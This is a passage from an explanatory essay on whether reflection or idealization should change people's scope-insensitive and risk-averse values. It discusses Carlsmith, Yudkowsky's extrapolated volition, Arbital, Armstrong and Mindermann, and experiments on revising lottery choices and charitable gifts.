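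These objections matter less for a small rescue, because Leo only needs to know what treatment would mean for eight families, not what every possible life is like. But the objections become serious when we ask whether value has a ceiling at billions of lives, since no human could vividly imagine them all. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself who could, "galaxy Joe", whose brain is the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light that compute something Carlsmith has no concept for, and says that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become an alien.

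### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a goal for an AI far more intelligent than people. He didn't trust himself or any other programmer to write down the right moral principles, so he wanted the AI to work out what humanity would want. He called the procedure an "initial dynamic", meaning a starting point that humanity's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or replace. It asks what people would want under four conditions:

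- **If they knew more.** Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so there is a sense in which he wants box B.
- **If they thought faster.** Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, he would have found a simpler way and preferred it.
- **If they were more the people they wished they were.** Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but he is really acting out of hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and with less of it he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky wouldn't count killing Steve as part of what Fred wants in this extended sense.
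- **If they had grown up farther together.** People change one another's minds, so the AI shouldn't predict what each would conclude alone in a padded cell.

People's wishes also determine which of their desires the AI should extrapolate, and the AI looks for wishes that people would come to agree on.

The first two conditions would show Leo the consequences of a low ceiling, such as turning down the 85% chance of saving all eight children. The third may matter most. Under it, the procedure should strengthen Leo's concern for large groups if he wishes he cared more about them, but it gives no reason to change him if he is content with how he cares. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page on an AI alignment website, describes a version for a single person that gives her more knowledge, more arguments to consider, and more self-knowledge and self-control. It adds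 that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others. Nora would let her principle control her feelings, but Leo might not.

Yudkowsky named three ways that extrapolating a person's values can go badly. "Spread" is unpredictability in what she would come to want, "muddle" is self-contradiction, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. The more distant the result, the more caution it needs, especially before the AI acts on it. If incomprehensible future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, that may be a good reason not to destroy cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with them. By the same reasoning, if Leo's distant self valued lives linearly for reasons Leo couldn't follow, the AI should be slow to spend everything he has on strangers.

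Yudkowsky also thought that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He revised the proposal as he wrote it, deciding that rules like this one probably belonged in a later arrangement that humanity might choose, not in the starting procedure. He acknowledged that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard. He could accept that, provided that people ended up somewhere good to live. This may be sensible for someone designing an AI, but it doesn't help a person who wants to know whether her own values are bounded.

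### Errors and attitudes

Many scope-insensitive responses contain ordinary mistakes that the procedures would mostly agree on correcting. Examples include a false belief about how many people a programme can save, an error in adding up several rescues, or a failure to notice a number that the person would have used.

Dependence on wording is harder to correct. Someone who chooses the certain option under one wording and the gamble under another wording of the same choice has a reason to revise one of her answers, but she could settle on either option.

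Leo's considered view that further children add little value may contain none of these mistakes. Someone could call the view biased, but Carlsmith asks what an evaluative bias would be if there is no independent truth about value for it to depart from. The same question applies to other qualities that philosophers build into their idealizations, such as empathy, vivid imagination or a cool head. A procedure that makes Leo more empathetic may well change his answer, but its designer has already decided that he ought to care more.

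Separating errors from attitudes is hard in the laboratory as well. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) tries to distinguish random error in how people perceive numbers and payments from random variation in how altruistic they are. The experimental treatment had a larger estimated effect on perceptual error than on variation in altruism. The analysis also gave some evidence that people perceive even their own altruistic preferences with noise. However, the data increased the researcher's uncertainty about one part of the model, so this separation depends heavily on the statistical model.

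### Leaving values as they are

A designer who has no neutral grounds for removing an attitude could leave it alone. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a similar default, under which a person's extrapolated outlook should seem as normal as possible from her earlier point of view, except where a change clearly corrects an error.

The Arbital page gives the example of people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is only the motion of particles. They could decide that warmth was an illusion and stop valuing it, or they could keep valuing it with a new understanding of what it is. Both responses are consistent, so a desire for consistency doesn't determine which one they should choose. The page recommends the second because it changes their values less.

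Suppose they had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and built a moral theory on the value of caloric. Arbital suggests that they go back to the feelings about warmth they had before the false theory and start again from there, rather than look for the nearest thing to caloric, such as electricity.

This default seems to favour Leo. If his flat response doesn't come from a mistake, the procedure shouldn't change it. But Nora's belief that every life counts equally is also part of her values, and Arbital describes several ways to handle explicit moral beliefs like hers. A designer could preserve them wherever possible, distrust those that rest on fragile reasoning, or discard them all and extrapolate only from people's basic feelings. Nora would probably keep her principle under the first option but lose it under the last, and then she and Leo would start again from the same feeling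 about one child and eight.

Undoing the effects of false beliefs could also remove values that no one meant to remove. According to Arbital, people may have come to believe in equal rights partly through factual mistakes, such as the belief that God created all souls equal, and Christian theology seems to have contributed to the movement against slavery. A procedure that undid every moral belief with a mistake in its history might undo the principle that strangers' lives matter equally. But people are bad at building moral theories, and preserving all of those theories could leave an incoherent set of values.

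Arbital considers letting one person look at the result of each option and reject any they find horrifying. Its counterargument is that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by how little people in the future would think of a glorious death in battle, and so might have rejected a future that people today would prefer.

### Why idealize at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch challenged the view that a person's idealized attitudes make things valuable. Better conditions for judging usually matter because they help people discover facts that don't depend on their attitudes. Someone who wants to know the time should ask a person with a working watch, because that person is more likely to be right. But if attitudes create value, the idealized person has no independent fact about value to get right, so it is unclear why her attitudes should count for more than the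 actual person's.

Sobel replied in 2009 that people want things as they really are. Someone who wants a drink and reaches for a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin, doesn't want what is in the glass. She has to know the facts for her attitude to be about what she is choosing. Sobel's argument is a good reason to make sure Leo knows what each appeal would achieve, but not a reason to make him more empathetic.

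Carlsmith examines three ways to choose an idealization and finds problems with each. The first is to look for a procedure that is best whatever the person's attitudes are. Full information is the most promising candidate, but someone could know all the facts and still not know how to resolve a conflict between two things she values.

A second option is to use the procedure the person favours, but she may be torn between several. If her preference determines which procedure is right, she can't be mistaken about it, yet she might reasonably change her mind on learning that the procedure she chose would destroy something she loves. It is also unclear why her attitudes about procedures should overrule her other attitudes.

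The third is to use the procedure that she would favour after being idealized. This is circular unless she already knows how to idealize herself, and her approval afterwards is weak evidence that the procedure was right. Someone brainwashed into caring only about making paperclips could be grateful for the brainwashing. Nora and Leo could also approve of whichever of the three rules in the table they had followed, since each rule leaves them with values that make its result seem right.

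In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one reader suggested idealizing a person's values in small steps, with the person at each stage approving the next. This would avoid trusting a procedure just because the person who comes out of it approves of it. But the reader thought the method would lose much of its value once the most obvious problems were fixed, and that even the first steps could change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

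Carlsmith thinks all reasonable procedures might converge, but he doesn't assume it. He also suggests tolerating some disagreement, since several idealized selves can still agree on a great deal. Few if any of his idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him. Similarly, few reasonable procedures would preserve a preference for helping one child over helping eight at the same cost, even if they left people divided about whether value has a ceiling at billions of lives. Carlsmith would treat his idealized selves as advisers and decide for himself how far to trust them. On this view, Leo can learn a lot from what he would think on reflection, but he doesn't have to accept it.

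Economists face a similar objection when they try to recover people's true preferences by correcting for their mistakes. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They saw no evidence that such an agent exists. Suppose a cafeteria customer chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. Even with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, he might still want whichever he sees first, without any error in his reasoning.

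Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct particular mistakes without assuming that people have a complete set of underlying rational preferences. That seems right, but it limits what economists can achieve. They can correct Leo's beliefs about the appeals, but must stop there if no mistake remains. Some recent work on AI takes a similar view of preferences. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes them as forming through reflection in new situations, so they rarely exist beforehand to be extracted. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that any method for finding out what people prefer depends on assumptions about what is worth caring about, and recommends stating those assumptions openly.

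### What behaviour can't settle

An observer can't avoid such assumptions by studying everything a person does, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. Even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation, any reward function fits her behaviour when combined with a suitable planner, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever she wants.

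The donor who would pay almost as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 may place a limit on the value of saving birds and choose perfectly by that standard. She may instead value every bird equally but pay little attention to numbers. Or she may want birds to die and be so irrational that she always chooses what is worst by her own standards. Nobody believes the last explanation, but her choices don't rule it out.

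Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. They measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. In one of the simplest theories, a person wants only to do whatever she does, and so never makes a mistake. A realistic account of her aims and biases takes a longer program. Reversing both her aims and her planner in that account, as in the story of the donor who wants birds to die, adds almost nothing to its length. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, and nobody has a precise definition of one. But it suggests that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which he can't get from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann think that people share many such assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is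 being irrational.

Later work in economics shows how much an observer can learn given certain assumptions. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) proves that, in one model of how people use information, the probabilities of their choices between pairs of options determine the distribution of their beliefs and, apart from the choice of units, their utilities. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people with limited attention and obtains only a weak result in general, but a much stronger one if their prior beliefs are close enough to the truth. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out that a government doesn't know how preferences and departures from rationality combine in a population, and that weaker assumptions usually only narrow the range of possible preferences.

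These results are compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's, because each relies on a model of how people choose. An economist who assumes that donors pay limited attention to numbers may conclude that they value each additional bird equally, while one who assumes full attention would conclude from the same payments that additional birds add little value for them.

### Leaving it to later reflection

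Someone unsure of her values could act on her best guess about what she would conclude later. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor calls this deferring to moral reflection. He imagines a comfortable place to think, with a superintelligent adviser and virtual-reality experiments that use copies of a person to test how she would have turned out under other circumstances. She could find out, for example, whether reading the same philosophers in a different order would have changed her mind.

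Gloor distinguishes between conservative reflection, in which a person protects some of her existing convictions, and open-minded reflection, in which she learns as much as she can before forming any. He thinks neither is always better. Open-minded reflection must become more conservative at some point or it will never end, and the person has to make judgments about how to reflect before she begins. If she can trust herself to design years of experiments on her own mind, she may also be able to trust some of her moral convictions now.

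The setting could influence the result. Gloor notes that some people commit themselves to helping others because they feel desperate about urgent problems, as Soares describes in his essay on caring. In a quiet retreat with the outside world on pause, there would be nobody to rescue, and Nora might never form the commitment she would have formed in a hospital. Being alone for years could also distort her judgment, but any companions she chose would influence it too. If small differences like these led her to different values each time, Gloor would call her values under-defined. She would then have no single answer to discover, and would have to settle part of the question by forming a conviction.

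London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give a reason to reflect even without knowing where reflection will lead. They consider someone who looks more closely at an option and finds different ways to carry it out. Suppose Nora values giving to a children's hospital at 10. With some thought, she will distinguish funding research from funding treatment. She expects to value one at 14 and the other at 6, but doesn't yet know which. Giving now without choosing between them has an expected value of 10, while thinking first lets her choose the one worth 14. London and Mohseni prove that such reflection always has a positive expected benefit if it takes no time or other resources and might reveal a difference in value. When it does take resources, she should stop once the expected gain from further thought is worth less than the resources it would use.

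Their proof assumes that a person's current valuation of an option equals the average valuation she expects to have after reflection. This assumption fails for someone who expects reflection to make her care more about strangers, as Dai predicted, but doesn't yet value helping them more. The theorem also leaves out experiences that transform what a person values. So it gives Nora and Leo a reason to think more carefully about their options, but no reason to expect either to move towards the other's view.

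They would also have to decide when to take the result as final. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper about how AI systems change their users' preferences, measures reflective endorsement by whether a person supports what happened, judged by her preferences at a chosen later time. The answer can depend on which time is chosen. Leo might stand by his equal gifts after an evening's thought, regret them after a year of volunteering on a children's ward, and defend them again ten years later.

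## Do people keep their risk-averse choices when they reconsider them?

Psychologists and economists have studied how reflection affects choices under risk by letting people revise them. They usually show someone a principle alongside choices of her own that break it, and ask whether she wants to change anything. The rescue director in the earlier example broke the independence axiom. She preferred saving 900 lives for certain to an even chance of saving 2,000, but she also preferred a 5% chance of saving 2,000 to a 10% chance of saving 900. If she accepts the axiom, she can switch to the gamble in the first case or to the 10% chance of saving 900 in the second. She can also keep both choices and reject the axiom, as Buchak's theory would allow.

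She would become less cautious by switching to the gamble and more cautious by switching to the 10% chance. Someone who picks the safer option both times can have a bounded or logarithmic utility curve and break no axiom. An experiment can therefore show that people want to be consistent without showing whether they want to take more risks. Most of these experiments measured only consistency.

### Arguments for and against independence

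In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives arguments for and against several axioms, discussed the axioms with them for about half an hour, and let them revise their choices. Most of the choices obeyed the axioms, either from the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that he had steered the executives towards the axioms in the discussion.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead. In a 1974 experiment with only 29 people, who made hypothetical choices, few changed their answers after reading an argument against them. In another experiment, people read arguments for and against the independence axiom before choosing. They found the argument against it more convincing, even in an Allais problem where most of them then obeyed the axiom. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) call this result puzzling in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*.

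Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, repeated the test with 147 people and real money. They tested the sure-thing principle, Savage's version of independence, under which people should ignore any event in which both options give the same result. According to Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, people broke the principle systematically after reading the arguments but not before, just as they had in 1974. A second study by Humphrey and Kruse in 2025 also found that violations persisted.

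Each person read arguments against their own earlier choices, so someone who had obeyed the principle read a case for breaking it. This may be why violations became more systematic. A person who had not thought about how it would feel to give up a certain win and end up with nothing now had a reason to take the certain win.

### Choosing rules before choosing lotteries

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which principles they wanted to follow before showing them any conflict between those principles and their choices. The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first saw rules presented as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for lotteries. For each rule, they could have the experimenters apply it to a later choice for them or make that choice themselves, and either decision could affect their pay. The rules included six standard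 axioms and the opposite of each. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C gets C instead of A. Participants selected the standard axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time.

Participants then chose among lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked lotteries that had led people to break the axioms in earlier studies. People who had selected an axiom broke it about as often as people who had not. Participants were then shown each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices, and they could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. When the rule was a standard axiom, they changed their choices to fit it in 47% of cases, dropped it in 13% and left the conflict alone in 37%. When the rule was the opposite of an axiom, they dropped it in 35% of cases and changed their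 choices to fit it in 20%.

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people often regard their violations as mistakes. But the results varied a great deal from one axiom to another.

| Axiom | What it requires | Changed choices to fit the axiom | Changed choices to fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Answering the same question the same way each time | 79% | 43% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Picking A from A and B after picking A from A, B and C | 78% | 14% |
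| Transitivity | Preferring A to C after preferring A to B and B to C | 66% | 0% |
| Branch independence | Keeping the same preference when a result that both options share changes to another shared result | 55% | 25% |
| Independence | Keeping the same preference when both options carry the same added chance of a third lottery | 34% | 24% |
| Dominance | Preferring the option with the better chance of beating any given amount | 29% | 44% |

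Even people who had selected the independence axiom, and then saw that they had broken it, usually didn't change their choices to fit it. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this axiom again with 500 people online. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well. Revisions that favor a rule and its opposite equally often are poor evidence that people accept the rule.

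The online participants also took a test of how well they resist tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their lottery choices to fit the independence axiom in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%. This is the opposite of what one would expect if careful thought led people to accept independence. Perhaps some participants used the axiom to settle choices they had found difficult. One wrote that the choices that broke the axiom had been the hardest, and that they had switched them all.

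Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reproduced the original figures from the original data. But they objected that the analysis treated several choices by one person as if they came from different people, and gave more weight to axioms with more questions. After correcting for both problems, they still found that, overall, people revised towards the axioms more than towards their opposites. When they examined each axiom separately, the difference was statistically significant only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

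They then tested irrelevant alternatives online with a new sample of 451 Americans. Among people who had selected the axiom and then broken it, the average person corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect was real, but people left most violations uncorrected. 78% of people selected the axiom and 51% selected its opposite, so at least 29% selected two rules that contradict each other, and many of them can't have thought hard about either.

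Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who break independence are rejecting it, but also that people may fail to notice when they break an axiom that involves combining lotteries, such as independence, branch independence or dominance. Only the first explanation implies that people have reflected and reached a view, since they can't reflect on a conflict they don't see. The revision rates are compatible with both explanations. The missing effect for consistency is also weak evidence, since the original data contained only seven conflicts with the opposite of that axiom.

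### Mistakes and intentional violations

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in a later version of *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, thought that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the axioms. Absurd opposites could make the standard axioms look more attractive, and people who see a simple rule with no argument against it may assume that it is correct. Herweg and colleagues left out the opposites and called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a rule. They also presented the lotteries in a way that could give people a reason to break the axioms. One of their questions offered these two options:

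| Chance of each event | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Option 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both options give a 20% chance of €30. Option 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and option 2 only a 38% chance, so the dominance axiom favours option 1. But a person who takes option 1 has a 20% chance of getting nothing when option 2 would have given her €30, and she may want to avoid regretting her choice.

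The 237 participants, mostly students in Bonn, selected the study's four axioms 61% of the time on average, from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence. At the end, they could revise their opinion of each axiom and every choice it applied to, whether or not the two conflicted. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if the person ended up not endorsing the axiom and still breaking it.

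By this standard, about 70% of the clearly classifiable violations were intentional. Slightly fewer than half of the participants were clearly classifiable. Of these, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% broke axioms only by mistake, and 52% (about 23% of all participants) intentionally broke at least one.

Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from which people each team counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could revise only violations of axioms they had selected, so their results leave out people who had rejected an axiom from the start. When Herweg and colleagues removed such people from their data, the intentional share of clear violations fell from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 45% to 13% for dominance. The layout of the lotteries mattered less. Another 112 people saw the same lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, which didn't show what both options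 would pay in the same event. Nobody violated dominance in that format, but at least 71% of the clear violations of each of the other axioms were intentional.

"Intentional" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. A participant who wanted to make her own choices and later changed nothing would count as intentionally breaking any axiom she had broken. But Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone can agree with a rule and not select it because she expects to follow it anyway. She might also leave her answers unchanged because she is tired. However, fatigue doesn't easily explain the 29% of intentional cases in which the person first selected the axiom and dropped it only after seeing how it applied to her choices.

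The results for branch independence matter most for risk aversion, because Allais's original pair of choices violates that axiom. About 91% of the clear violations were intentional. This agrees with Humphrey and Kruse's finding that people often keep violating Savage's principle after hearing the case for it.

### Reconsidering retirement plans

Benjamin and colleagues measured whether people became less cautious as well as more consistent. In the 2021 revision of their paper, 596 Cornell students imagined investing for retirement. The outcomes were amounts they could spend each year from age 65. In one version, a student could choose at 35 between a safe plan that would give her $100,000 a year and a risky plan with an even chance of doing well or badly by the time she was 50. If the risky plan did well, she could then choose between $150,000 for certain and an even chance of $225,000 or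 $108,000. If it did badly, she could choose between $72,000 for certain and an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.

The students made choices about these plans in seven formats. One showed the whole tree of decisions, and another showed only the final probability of each income. The researchers thought the independence axiom was too hard for most people to grasp, so they broke it into six simpler principles. Each requires a person to make the same choice in two of the formats. One principle is that it shouldn't matter whether a student sees a gamble as two chance steps or as one step with the same final probabilities. Together with transitivity and two technical assumptions, the six principles are equivalent to expected utility theory for choices over time.

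Without ever stating the principles, the researchers showed each student pairs of her own answers and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. She could keep both answers, change either one or change both. If her preferences went in a circle, she could rank the options or decline to. She then repeated these steps. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and went through the whole procedure again.

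| Among the 237 students who returned | First choices | Final choices |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistencies between formats, as a share of those possible | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Preferences that went in a circle, as a share of those possible | 38.1% | 5.3% |

When two of their answers conflicted, these students revised them to agree 46.0% of the time. In placebo cases, where the two answers already agreed, students made changes only 1.9% of the time.

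Students showed no more support by the end for the principle that a student should make the same choices at 50 whether or not she also has to make the earlier choice at 35. They broke it in 13.9% of possible cases at the beginning and 14.2% at the end. Those who broke it became more cautious about as often as they became bolder. Someone who has turned down a safe $100,000 may judge later results against that sum, but a simple theory of this kind doesn't predict a roughly even split.

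To measure risk aversion, Benjamin and colleagues fitted a utility curve to the students' choices at each stage. At the start, the typical curve was roughly the cube root of income. A student with this curve would be mildly risk-averse: she would value an even chance of $150,000 or $72,000 as highly as about $106,000 for certain, slightly less than the gamble's average of $111,000. The researchers found no systematic change in average risk aversion across the stages, although the variance of the random error in the students' choices fell by about 70%.

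The students' actual choices did drift towards the riskier options, by about 0.4 percentage points at each stage. The researchers think this happened because students corrected their errors. Most students were comfortable enough with risk that they would have taken nearly every gamble without errors, so their errors were usually safe choices. Correcting these errors would make their choices riskier even if their attitude to risk stayed the same. This explanation depends on the researchers' model, which assumes that people's underlying preferences fit expected utility theory.

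If the model is right, reflection removed most of the inconsistency in the students' choices but not their risk aversion. We would expect this if their caution came mainly from how they valued income rather than from confusion about the questions. But they were not very cautious to begin with, so the experiment can't show whether more cautious people would also keep their aversion. The aversion they kept also doesn't suggest a ceiling on how much they could value income, since a cube root has no upper limit.

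When students explained why they had revised a choice, they said in 46% of their answers that they had made a mistake the first time, and in 38% that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as signs that the student accepted the principle. But the second explanation also fits Sugden's view that reflection sometimes creates a preference instead of uncovering one. Some evidence suggests that students were returning to preferences they already had. Among those who faced the same amounts of money in both sessions, first choices matched across sessions 72.5% of the time, and final choices 77.7%.

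### Other tests of whether caution is a mistake

Researchers can also look for mistakes without asking people to revise their choices. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three methods of doing this in experiments with more than 4,000 people, and got conflicting answers about whether caution over small stakes is a mistake.

- **Checking whether people understood their options.** This method gave no sign that the caution was a mistake.
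- **Treating low confidence as a sign of a poor decision.** By this method, the people who were not cautious were the ones making mistakes.
- **Giving people similar tasks that involve no risk.** Caution is objectively wrong in these tasks, but people showed it anyway, which suggests that their caution about real gambles is also a mistake.

Bernheim and colleagues then found problems with the last two methods. People often reported low confidence because a gamble might turn out badly, not because they thought they had chosen badly. Many people who were cautious in the risk-free tasks mistakenly thought those tasks involved risk. People who understood the tasks were still very cautious when there was a real risk, but much less so when there was none.

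This makes it less likely that caution over small gambles is just confusion. But checking people's understanding also failed to detect many clearly wrong choices in the risk-free tasks, so passing that check doesn't show that a choice is sound. Even when people understand a small gamble perfectly, Rabin's theorem rules out the diminishing value of wealth as a plausible reason for refusing it.

### Pressure and complexity

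People may revise their choices because they think the researchers want them to. Slovic and Tversky noticed that this is hard to avoid, because the more an experiment does to make people understand a principle and its appeal, the more it pushes them to accept it. Arguments against the principle push people to break it, and it is hard to know which pressure is stronger.

The placebo cases in the retirement study show that students didn't change their answers just because someone asked them to reconsider. But students whose answers already agreed had nothing to feel embarrassed about, so these cases don't rule out pressure to be consistent. When a student's answers conflicted, the screen said that she had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another. Benjamin and colleagues now recommend "and", because "but" hints at an error. The study also gave each option the same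 letters in every format, which may have suggested that the answers should match. Students said they had chosen what the experimenters wanted in only about 1% of revisions, but people who respond to this kind of pressure may not notice it or admit it.

Reconsidering seems to make people's choices slightly more consistent, even when nobody mentions a principle or points out a conflict. Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman had people make 25 risky choices twice, then let them revise some of those choices. On an index where 1 means full agreement with expected utility theory, the average score rose from 0.676 to 0.761.

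Complexity can make people look more committed to their choices than they are. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory study, 90% of participants selected dominance, more than any other axiom, but they left 49% of their violations of it unchanged. The format of the lotteries gave participants no obvious reason to prefer the worse option, so they probably didn't see why it was worse, rather than deciding to keep it.

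Breaking independence into small principles may explain why the students in the retirement study revised their choices so much more readily. But a person can accept every small step and still reject the conclusion, as many people do when a chain of comparisons leads from torture to dust specks. A student who agreed with all six principles might decide to give one up after learning that together they forbid the usual Allais choices, but the experiment did not give students that opportunity.

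### From money to lives

Benjamin and colleagues review several experiments that tested reflection on choices about lives, using versions of the "Asian disease" problem. In one, Paul Miller and Nancy Fagley asked people to write down their reasons before choosing, and the difference in choices between the "saved" and "lost" wordings disappeared. Winston Sieck and Frank Yates did the same in three experiments and found that the difference shrank but remained.

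Two other studies showed people both wordings at once. The share who chose the gamble fell between the shares for each wording alone. James Druckman, who ran one of these studies, treated the result as people's real preference, unaffected by wording. Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker and Tversky, who ran the other, thought that if someone's choices change with the wording, those choices alone can't show what she really prefers. Neither study recorded how the same person chose under each wording separately, so the averages can't show who changed their mind or in which direction.

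In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether professional philosophers resist the effects of wording better than other academics. They gave both groups a version of the disease problem, along with trolley problems, in which a person must decide whether to sacrifice one life to save several. The wording affected the philosophers' answers at least as much as the other academics'. The researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it, but this did not reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among people who knew about framing, claimed expertise on the issue or said they already had a stable opinion.

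When philosophers' answers depend on the wording, they don't show a settled aversion to risking lives. But a general request to consider other descriptions may prompt less revision than seeing that two of one's own answers conflict. Seeing such a conflict led the Cornell students to revise their answers.

The studies in which people saw such conflicts used money, so their results may not carry over to lives. Extra income matters less to a person the richer she is, but the second thousand people saved in a rescue are different people from the first thousand, and each has just as much to lose. A student could remain cautious about her pension and, after equally careful thought, decide to gamble in a rescue because the gamble gives everyone in danger a better chance of surviving. Or she could become more cautious with lives than with money, because she would find it harder to forgive herself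 if everyone died.

None of these experiments tested whether people stay cautious about lives after hearing the argument from Harsanyi's theorem. A researcher could offer people a choice between saving 900 of 2,000 people for certain and an even chance of saving all 2,000. The researcher could then show those who chose the 900 that each person's chance of survival is higher under the gamble if the rescue service picks whom to save by lot. If they still chose the safe plan, the researcher could ask whether they would want the service to make the same choice if they were among the 2,000.

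## Do people give more weight to numbers when they think longer?

Experiments on charitable giving test how reflection affects concern for larger numbers of people. Researchers ask some participants to think carefully, teach them about a bias or show them two appeals side by side, then compare their gifts with those of people who simply answered one appeal. In the best-known experiments, careful thought made people less generous towards one person without reliably making them more generous towards many. Comparing two options usually leads people to favour the larger number, but it is much harder to tell how strongly.

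### A lesson about Baby Jessica

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for completing an unrelated survey, then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others read figures about food shortages and displacement affecting millions of people in four African countries. Before the appeal, half of the participants read a short lesson on how people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. Its example was "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas and received more than $700,000 from the public.

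| Average gift | Rokia | Millions of people |
|---|---|---|
| Without the lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| With the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson cut gifts to Rokia by about half and barely changed gifts to the millions. Small and colleagues had predicted this because they thought deliberation could override sympathy but could not easily create it. In another of their experiments, adding the statistics to Rokia's story lowered the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. In a third experiment, people gave her less after doing arithmetic problems than after describing their feelings about words such as "baby".

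We can learn little from this experiment about how people value numbers, though the results may look like Dai's "shut up and divide" because people became consistent by caring less about the one. A few dollars can help only a few people, however many are hungry. Someone who values every life equally, and thinks a dollar does as much good through either appeal, should give the same to both. People who had read the lesson came close to doing so.

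The original difference between the two appeals may not be robust. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study and records it as a failure. In that attempt, Maximilian Maier and colleagues found that whether people read about an identified victim or about statistics explained almost none of the variation in gifts, probably no more than 0.3%. They also reanalysed an earlier review of 22 experiments and found that the average effect almost disappeared after they corrected for journals' preference for positive results.

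If people don't already favour the identified child, there is no extra generosity for a lesson to remove. But Maier's participants made hypothetical donations, so people might still favour the child when giving real money. In the original data, donations to the millions were low with or without the lesson, and the failed replication gives no reason to think a lesson would raise them.

### One child or eight, after some thought

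Earlier research found that people give more to one sick child than to eight. In *Thinking, good and bad?*, Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues (2022) tested whether deliberation changes this. Their participants were 245 students in Israel and 655 people in Sweden, mostly students. Each could win a prize of 100 shekels or 250 kronor, worth about $30, and said how much of it they would give away if they won. The appeal showed the names and photographs of either one three-year-old with cancer or eight.

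One group answered straight away. Another was told to consider the decision carefully and rely only on rational considerations. A third rated how much four things should affect the decision: their empathy, the number of children, the scope of the problem and how strongly they identified with the case. The second and third groups gave similar amounts, so this table combines them.

| Average gift | One child | Eight children |
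|---|---|---|
| Israel, answered straight away | 65.0 shekels | 39.2 shekels |
| Israel, deliberated | 46.6 shekels | 52.1 shekels |
| Sweden, answered straight away | 130.5 kronor | 121.4 kronor |
| Sweden, deliberated | 111.4 kronor | 132.5 kronor |

In Israel, deliberation reliably lowered gifts to the single child, but the increase in gifts to the group of eight could have been chance. People who deliberated gave about 5 shekels more to the group than to the single child, but that difference could also have been chance. Individual answers varied so much that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 shekels less for the group to 17 shekels more.

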